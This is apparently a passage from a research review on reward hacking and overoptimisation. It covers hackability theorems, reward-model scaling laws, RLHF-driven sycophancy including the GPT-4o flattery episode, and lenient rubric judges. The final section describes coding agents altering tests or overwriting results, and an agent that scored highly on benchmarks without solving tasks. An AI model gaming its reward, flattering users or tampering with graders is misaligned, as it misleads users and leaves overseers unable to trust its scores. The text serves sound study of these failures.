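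They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it in 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, whereas the exploit in the theorem needs very little divergence.

The evidence suggests that errors are light-tailed but cannot establish it, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and the tests measured total scores rather than errors. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would rule out overoptimisation, yet other researchers had already measured it in learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, perhaps because outputs that exploit the reward model also have features people dislike. If so, overoptimisation in practice depends less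 on rare, enormous errors than on which kinds of output get inflated scores.

### When a proxy is hackable

These calculations concern particular distributions of error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect proxy could be safe regardless of how an algorithm optimises it. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the first reward function and J₂(π) under the second, the pair is hackable if some π and π′ satisfy

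J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and improving one reward can never lower the other. Ties are allowed.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. The robot can increase its reward by cleaning another room instead of the kitchen, but this leaves the owner no worse off.

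The proxy is unhackable only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, cleaning the attic on half of all days earns 0.5 under both reward functions. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 1 under the owner's reward function and 0 under the proxy. The two reward functions now rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy becomes hackable.

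Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, of which there are at least two. It covers stationary policies, which choose an action with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A set of such policies contains an open set if, for some policy in it, every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities is in it too. A reward function is trivial on a set if all the policies there earn the same, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies there identically. The theorem is then:

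If two reward functions are unhackable on a set of stationary policies that contains an open set, and neither is trivial on that set, they are equivalent on it.

So on such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective scores all the policies equally. A proxy that scores them all equally is useless to an optimiser. The set of all stationary policies meets the condition. So does the set of policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the best, so ignoring poor policies doesn't help. Restricting the agent to almost deterministic policies doesn't help either. Skalse and colleagues give a separate, simpler proof for the set of all policies that can depend on the past.

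The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets, every reward function does have a non-trivial, unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to this second theorem, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line. The paper also extends the analysis to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. On large policy sets, such a model, like a faulty reward, almost always ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. For finite sets, there is no general guarantee that a safe inaccurate model exists.

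Short summaries of the main theorem are often inaccurate. The abstract of Skalse and colleagues' paper states that, for the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is constant. Doubling every reward is a counterexample, because it doesn't change how policies are ranked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as ruling out any non-trivial unhackable proxy in any environment. This omits the exception for equivalent proxies and the condition on the policy set.

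Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broader human values. But they call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely an algorithm is to find either policy. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that are excellent by the true objective and poor by the proxy. For example, solving climate change would serve human values but score poorly on a dishwashing reward. An agent learning to wash dishes will not find that policy, and its failure to do so is no reason for alarm.

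### The geometry of overoptimisation

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the true objective often rises before it falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the number of times it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

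This picture also explains Skalse's theorem. If the directions of two reward functions differ in any way that affects how they rank policies, then an open set of policies always has room for a small step that increases one reward and decreases the other.

The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that starts inside it moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90 degrees, the true objective also rises until the optimiser reaches a face. The optimiser then has to move along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true objective.

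A walker who wants to go north has instructions to go as far north-east as possible. Walking 10 kilometres north-east takes them about 7 kilometres north. They then reach a fence that runs east-south-east. Following it for 5 kilometres takes them 1.9 kilometres further in the north-east direction, but also 1.9 kilometres back south. The instruction is equally inaccurate throughout, but it does no harm until the fence blocks the direct route.

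Karwowski and colleagues prove that each successive stretch of a path of steepest ascent raises the proxy more slowly per unit of distance. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction, which makes a loss on the true objective more likely as optimisation pressure increases. This loss is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true objective is smaller. Real training only approximates steepest ascent, but Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to follow a similar path.

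"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions. In each environment, one random reward function served as the true objective, and blending it with a second in different proportions produced a series of proxies. True reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of experiments, from a total of 30,400 data points.

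About four in five experiments showed no drop, even though Skalse's theorem implies that nearly all of these pairs of proxy and true objective were hackable over the full set of stationary policies. We can therefore infer little from hackability about how often drops occur. That proportion depends on the choice of environments and on how the proxies differed from the true objective, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

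### A definition based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, write out the correlation in full. For each state and action, take the proxy reward, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, and do the same for the true reward. Then

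r = average of (standardised proxy reward × standardised true reward)

where the average runs over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The proxy qualifies if r is above zero.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw's definition as less strict than Skalse's. Under Laidlaw's definition, a proxy that misranks many policies is not hackable if the policy that maximises it does at least as well as the base policy. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on the base policy, much as the harm in Neth's example of happiness and beauty depended on where people started.

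A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward offers little protection by itself. Liu and colleagues point out that the two can differ without limit in situations the base policy never reaches, and strong optimisation may lead an agent there. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Even in situations the base policy does reach, the correlation doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Both proxies in the table above have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, but at a score of 20 one implies a quality of 5 and the other a quality of 0.2.

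### How much the pessimistic results imply

If almost every proxy is hackable, we need to know how the true reward changes as optimisation pressure rises. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for certain methods that sample several outputs and select among them by score, the expected true reward either moves in one direction only or has a single turning point. The theorem applies when more pressure always shifts probability towards higher-scoring outputs, in the sense that the rate at which an output's log-probability changes with pressure is continuous and strictly increasing in its score. Best-of-n sampling meets these conditions.

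The true reward must therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it does not make hacking inevitable, because it allows the true reward to rise throughout. If there were a single turning point, designers who had found a peak could stop looking for a better one.

The theorem as stated covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score falls between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n sampling, the expected true reward rises from 0.09 for n = 1 to 0.71 for n = 25, falls to 0.10 for n = 1,000, then rises again to almost 1 for n = 100,000. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if the average true reward at a given score changes direction at most once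 as the score increases. That may often be a fair assumption, but designers would have to check it.

A different challenge comes from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, who show that some errors in a reward speed up training. They study policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, where the model treats outputs as unrelated to one another, the push towards an output is

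probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so training pushes the model towards the mediocre output roughly ninety times as strongly as towards the best one. The model becomes almost certain to give the mediocre output and then hardly learns, because there is too little variation left to learn from. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the model moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output starts out rare enough.

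The researchers found a similar effect when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half marks for following either one could leave the model following only the easier one. Giving marks only for following both could teach it to follow both. When the instructions were similarly difficult, both schemes tended to work well, and in some other cases only the scheme with half marks worked.

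Other errors barely affect training because they concern outputs that are improbable at the start. However, the formal guarantee only covers outputs whose initial probability is exponentially small in the length of training, so it offers least protection in long training runs, where overoptimisation is most likely. The proofs also assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

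Shang and colleagues used their analysis to improve a common test of reward models, which counts how often the model ranks a better answer above a worse one. Their version ignores some errors that are unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true objective. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than the standard one, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Counting a reward model's mistakes is therefore a poor way to predict the damage it will do, and nobody yet has a reliable alternative.

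Optimising a proxy may lower the true objective and still leave people better off than they would be without the system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a proxy's hackability does not show whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They also criticise Laidlaw's definition, because a policy can do worse than an excellent base policy without being harmful, and because a single threshold cannot separate a slight loss from a disaster.

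They propose a scale with two fixed points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which they define using the simplest probability distribution, the one with the shortest computer program. In the building game Minecraft, for example, the baseline might be a city that a player has spent years on and continues to improve, and the orthogonal value that of a world filled with random blocks. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

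V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In Marklund and colleagues' worked example, a small grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half. The orthogonal value replaces the "primordial value" from their earlier work. They now think the primordial value depended too much on facts about the environment that are hard to know.

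The definitions give different results for the recommendation system from the last section. Its proxy is hackable in Skalse's sense because true utility falls from 20 to 14.1 while the proxy rises. Assuming that the proxy correlates with true utility at the start, hacking occurs in Laidlaw's sense if the system runs to the end, where true utility is below its starting value of 16, but not if it stops when true utility is 19.5. If true utility would have stayed at 16 without the system, and the orthogonal value is 0, the final result is catastrophic to a degree of only about 0.12. All three judgements require knowing the true utility, which the designers could not fully measure.

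## Reward models trained on human judgements

The most important proxy in chatbot training is a reward model fitted to human judgements. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy-tailed errors in two such models, yet optimising hard against a reward model still tends to make answers worse. The errors that cause this can come from the raters, the fitting or the optimisation itself.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

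*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure starts with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the one they prefer.

The next step fits a reward model to these choices. It normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

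P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of

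−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

as small as possible. If the chosen answer leads by three points, the pair adds only 0.05 to this average before division by the number of pairs. If the rejected answer leads by three points, the pair adds 3.05, so confident mistakes about the raters' choices are expensive.

The last step trains a policy π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

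where π₀ is the language model as it was before this step. If training found the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

An extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds relative to any other answer by 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The multiplier is the same whether the extra point reflects better quality or an error in the score.

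Labels can be wrong because a rater missed a factual mistake or preferred an answer that merely looked more thorough. Fitting the reward model to the labels adds more errors. A limited set of comparisons may not show whether raters liked an answer for its length or its content, and a single score cannot represent raters who want different things (a later section covers combining their preferences). Training the policy also changes the kind of answer the reward model has to score. As the policy's answers become less like those in the comparisons, the scores become less reliable. The KL penalty is meant to limit this shift.

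### Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for people

Measuring how true quality changes under optimisation would require human judgements at every stage, which would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

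The gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first term describes the gain that the proxy would deliver if it stayed equally reliable, and b determines how fast the losses build up.

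With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain from best-of-n is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and zero at d = 10. Further optimisation leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the peak is at 25 nats and the break-even point is at 100.

These values of a and b are only illustrative, because best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach 25 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for at most 1,000 samples, so the results beyond that tested its predictions.

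In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, it peaks at 2.7 and reaches zero at 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted less well.

Larger proxies were safer to optimise. For reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient a fitted every size of proxy, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

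A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is weak evidence that larger policies do not overoptimise the proxy more, since the experiment compared only two sizes, both far smaller than the models companies now use.

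At a given divergence, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score but did not improve the gold score. The penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement, and it also diverged further before overoptimisation set in. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases the divergence without optimising the proxy any further. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

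Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy learnt from. If that explanation is right, collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The reinforcement-learning formula then gives a gain of

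k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the new reward models add b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model. The curves therefore show how far a proxy departs from its labels under optimisation, but not how far those labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback in earlier work, that learnt only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on the same raters' judgements would presumably have given this behaviour a high score.

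### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which turns the formula for the optimal policy round. If π is optimal for some reward, then that reward must be

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The constants cancel when this expression for the reward is put into the Bradley–Terry formula. This lets a developer adjust the policy directly until it predicts the raters' choices, without training a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning.

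Rafailov and colleagues found the same problem in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which train without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each summary was better than one written by a person. As the penalty weakened and the policy moved further from its starting point, the win rate again rose and then fell. Some runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

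The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as d increases than they are for any exact formula.

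Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which constrains only the relative probabilities of the two answers in each comparison. Many different policies can therefore satisfy the same comparisons, and some give high probability to answers that no rater saw. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy in predicting raters' choices had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

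### How much preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{log M, K})

The number of comparisons or the permitted divergence, whichever is smaller, limits the gain. Further optimisation achieves nothing useful when there are few comparisons, and extra comparisons don't help when the limit on divergence is tight.

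In the theory behind the formula, the quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of N such draws exceeds the mean by about s√(2 log N) when N is large. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and a policy has no grounds for choosing among the others, so the logarithm of M limits the gain. A separate argument shows that a policy within K nats of the starting one can gain at most s√(2K). Combining the two gives

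gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach through best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192. The square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it still accounted for around 95 or 96 per cent. Log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some of the noisy cases, so the results support the logarithm more strongly than the square root.

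Either form implies steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent, and doubling the number to 600,000 would add less than 3 per cent.

This interpretation is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. So the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Second, the theory, taken literally, implies that a reward model learns nothing about answers outside its comparisons, but the test used new prompts. All of the measured gain must have come from generalising to new answers, which the theory represents only through the loosely defined p.

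Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence limit grow in line with log(pM). Without a measured value of p, this gives how fast the limit should grow, but not a usable value for it. They have not yet tested the law with human raters or with a policy that is being trained.

### Length, confidence and agreement

The curves show that reward models fail under optimisation pressure, but not which features they wrongly reward. Length is the best-documented example of such a feature. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then keep adding words that are no longer useful. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

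The same thing happens without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a DPO-trained policy's answers predicted its implied reward. Length predicted more of the reward for small models than for large ones, and more when the penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the curve but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse, so length cannot be the only feature causing it.

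A confident tone is plausibly a second example, but the evidence is much weaker. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists an authoritative tone and formatting among the easily learnt features that win raters' approval. It doesn't measure how much a confident tone adds to the score of an otherwise identical answer.

Researchers have more closely studied sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false or unwise belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the problem from the raters to the policy.

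Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it in 20 per cent of its answers. If the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correcting answer, optimal training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40 per cent. With β = 0.5, the rate rises to 65 per cent. If the starting model never agreed, training would have no effect because there would be no agreeing answers to make more likely.

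In practice, scores vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones, so the outcome depends on how strongly the model is optimised. When the KL penalty is very heavy, agreement increases only if agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in average score depends on the logarithm of the odds that raters choose agreement over correction, so a few cases where raters strongly prefer correction can outweigh many where they slightly prefer agreement.

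For example, a prompt might have ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correction. Nine of the ten beat the correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth, which is offensively servile, beats it only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of the comparisons, yet its average score is slightly below that of the correction. A very heavy KL penalty (β = 20, say), which allows only light optimisation, therefore slightly reduces agreement. With β = 1, however, the odds of agreement rise by about a third, because the policy can drop the servile answer and keep the other nine. A developer who tested only light optimisation would wrongly conclude that stronger optimisation also reduces agreement.

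To find out how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsements did on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. With best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where endorsements scored higher and decreased on the rest.

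Raters may prefer a wrong answer because they find agreement kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the same false belief. If shared false beliefs are an important reason, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon found the new version absurdly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

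OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

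A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and user ratings add two. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, flattery costs an answer 0.4 points. At 40 per cent, flattery earns it 0.2 points. Nothing about either signal has changed, but training now pushes the other way. (These weights are invented, as OpenAI did not publish the real ones.)

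The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

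The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If users like being flattered, a model trained to earn their approval will also do well in a trial that measures it. The testers' unease was valuable because it did not come from user ratings.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That points to an error in the labels. Even a reward model that predicted users' ratings perfectly would reward an answer that a user sincerely approves of now but may be worse off for later.

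The episode provides only limited evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the user ratings but kept the other changes. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Language models as judges

A language model can replace human raters, which makes judgements much cheaper. As Wang and colleagues point out, the policy then optimises another model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots. To make such judgements more precise, developers often give the judging model a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A rubric for a medical question might give three points for naming the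 likely cause and one for advising a visit to a doctor.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise

A reward model trained on human judgements can be biased towards answers that are long, flattering or claim to be good. Unlike random noise, this bias pushes training in a consistent direction, so optimisation can strengthen these traits instead of increasing the true reward.

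Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated judges' mistakes from flaws in the rubrics. They first compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives errors as a percentage of all criteria judged.

| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly refused, medicine | Wrongly refused, science |
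|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every judge in the table was more often too lenient than too strict. Leniency is more dangerous in training, because a policy can learn to produce outputs that the judge scores too highly.

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals they counted how many of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini, the weighted share of undeserved credit rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. A judge's accuracy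 on ordinary answers, as in the table, is therefore a poor predictor of how much of a policy's later progress will be spurious.

In about a third of the judges' mistakes, they gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In another third, they gave credit for something the answer had left out or only implied. Most of the rest involved answers that were on topic but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme version called "vacuous credit", in which judges give high marks to empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is entirely missing.

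The medical results also showed the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found. On HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rubric rewards on material unlike the training data.

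A better judge did not solve the problem, however, because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and about one point lower each for relevance and factual correctness.

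The rubrics gave 90 per cent of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The trained model therefore wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. The reader's time and the accuracy of the extra claims were neglected, much like the unmentioned features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

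Mahmoud and colleagues have shown only that these changes occurred together. They did not retrain the model on rubrics that gave more weight to errors, and they ran each configuration only once. Their panel of reference judges also consists of language models. The panel agreed with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that does not show that people would prefer the original model overall, as the panel did. The panel might have the same faults as the judges it was checking, or rate shorter answers more highly than patients do.

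## Systems that raise the score by interfering with the test

Because human and model judges make mistakes, developers often replace them with an automatic test. A program can run code and check the output, or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Flattery and extra length don't help an answer pass such a test, but passing is still a proxy for what developers want. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that developers who reward a model for passing unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) really want working code.

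*Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a website that ranks language models on reasoning puzzles, gives a harmless example. A model sees several plants, each labelled toxic or safe, and has to write a rule that explains the labels. The intended rule is that plants with purple leaves are toxic. If the model lists every plant with its label instead, a naive check marks the list as correct. Renaming the plants and checking again catches this, because the list depends on the old names and a real rule still works.

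A system can exploit a weak test without changing it, but an agent that can run programs may also be able to change the test. A chatbot affects its score only through its answer, whereas a coding agent often works on the same computer as the program that grades it. Its score then depends on both the code it submits and the state of the computer. The agent can raise its score by writing better code, or by finding a stored answer, altering the tests or overwriting the result. Such interference fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the agent's own action breaks the link between passing the test and writing code that works.

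### Faults in the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not consistently solved. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

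That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The total may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, but such faults are presumably rarer among problems that models usually solve.

Some tests were too narrow and required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for work that the task didn't ask for. In one example from OpenAI, the task came from a code change that fixed three problems, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

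The benchmark could also make models look better than they were. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmers' fix for some of the problems, presumably because it had seen those problems in training. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of that benchmark.

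Tests that reject correct work probably do more damage in training than in evaluation. If correct code earns no reward, training can reinforce only the policies that pass some other way, for example by finding out what the test checks.

A system can also score highly on a test without doing the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at Berkeley built to exploit benchmarks. It solved none of the tasks, but scored 100 per cent on six benchmarks, about 98 per cent on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

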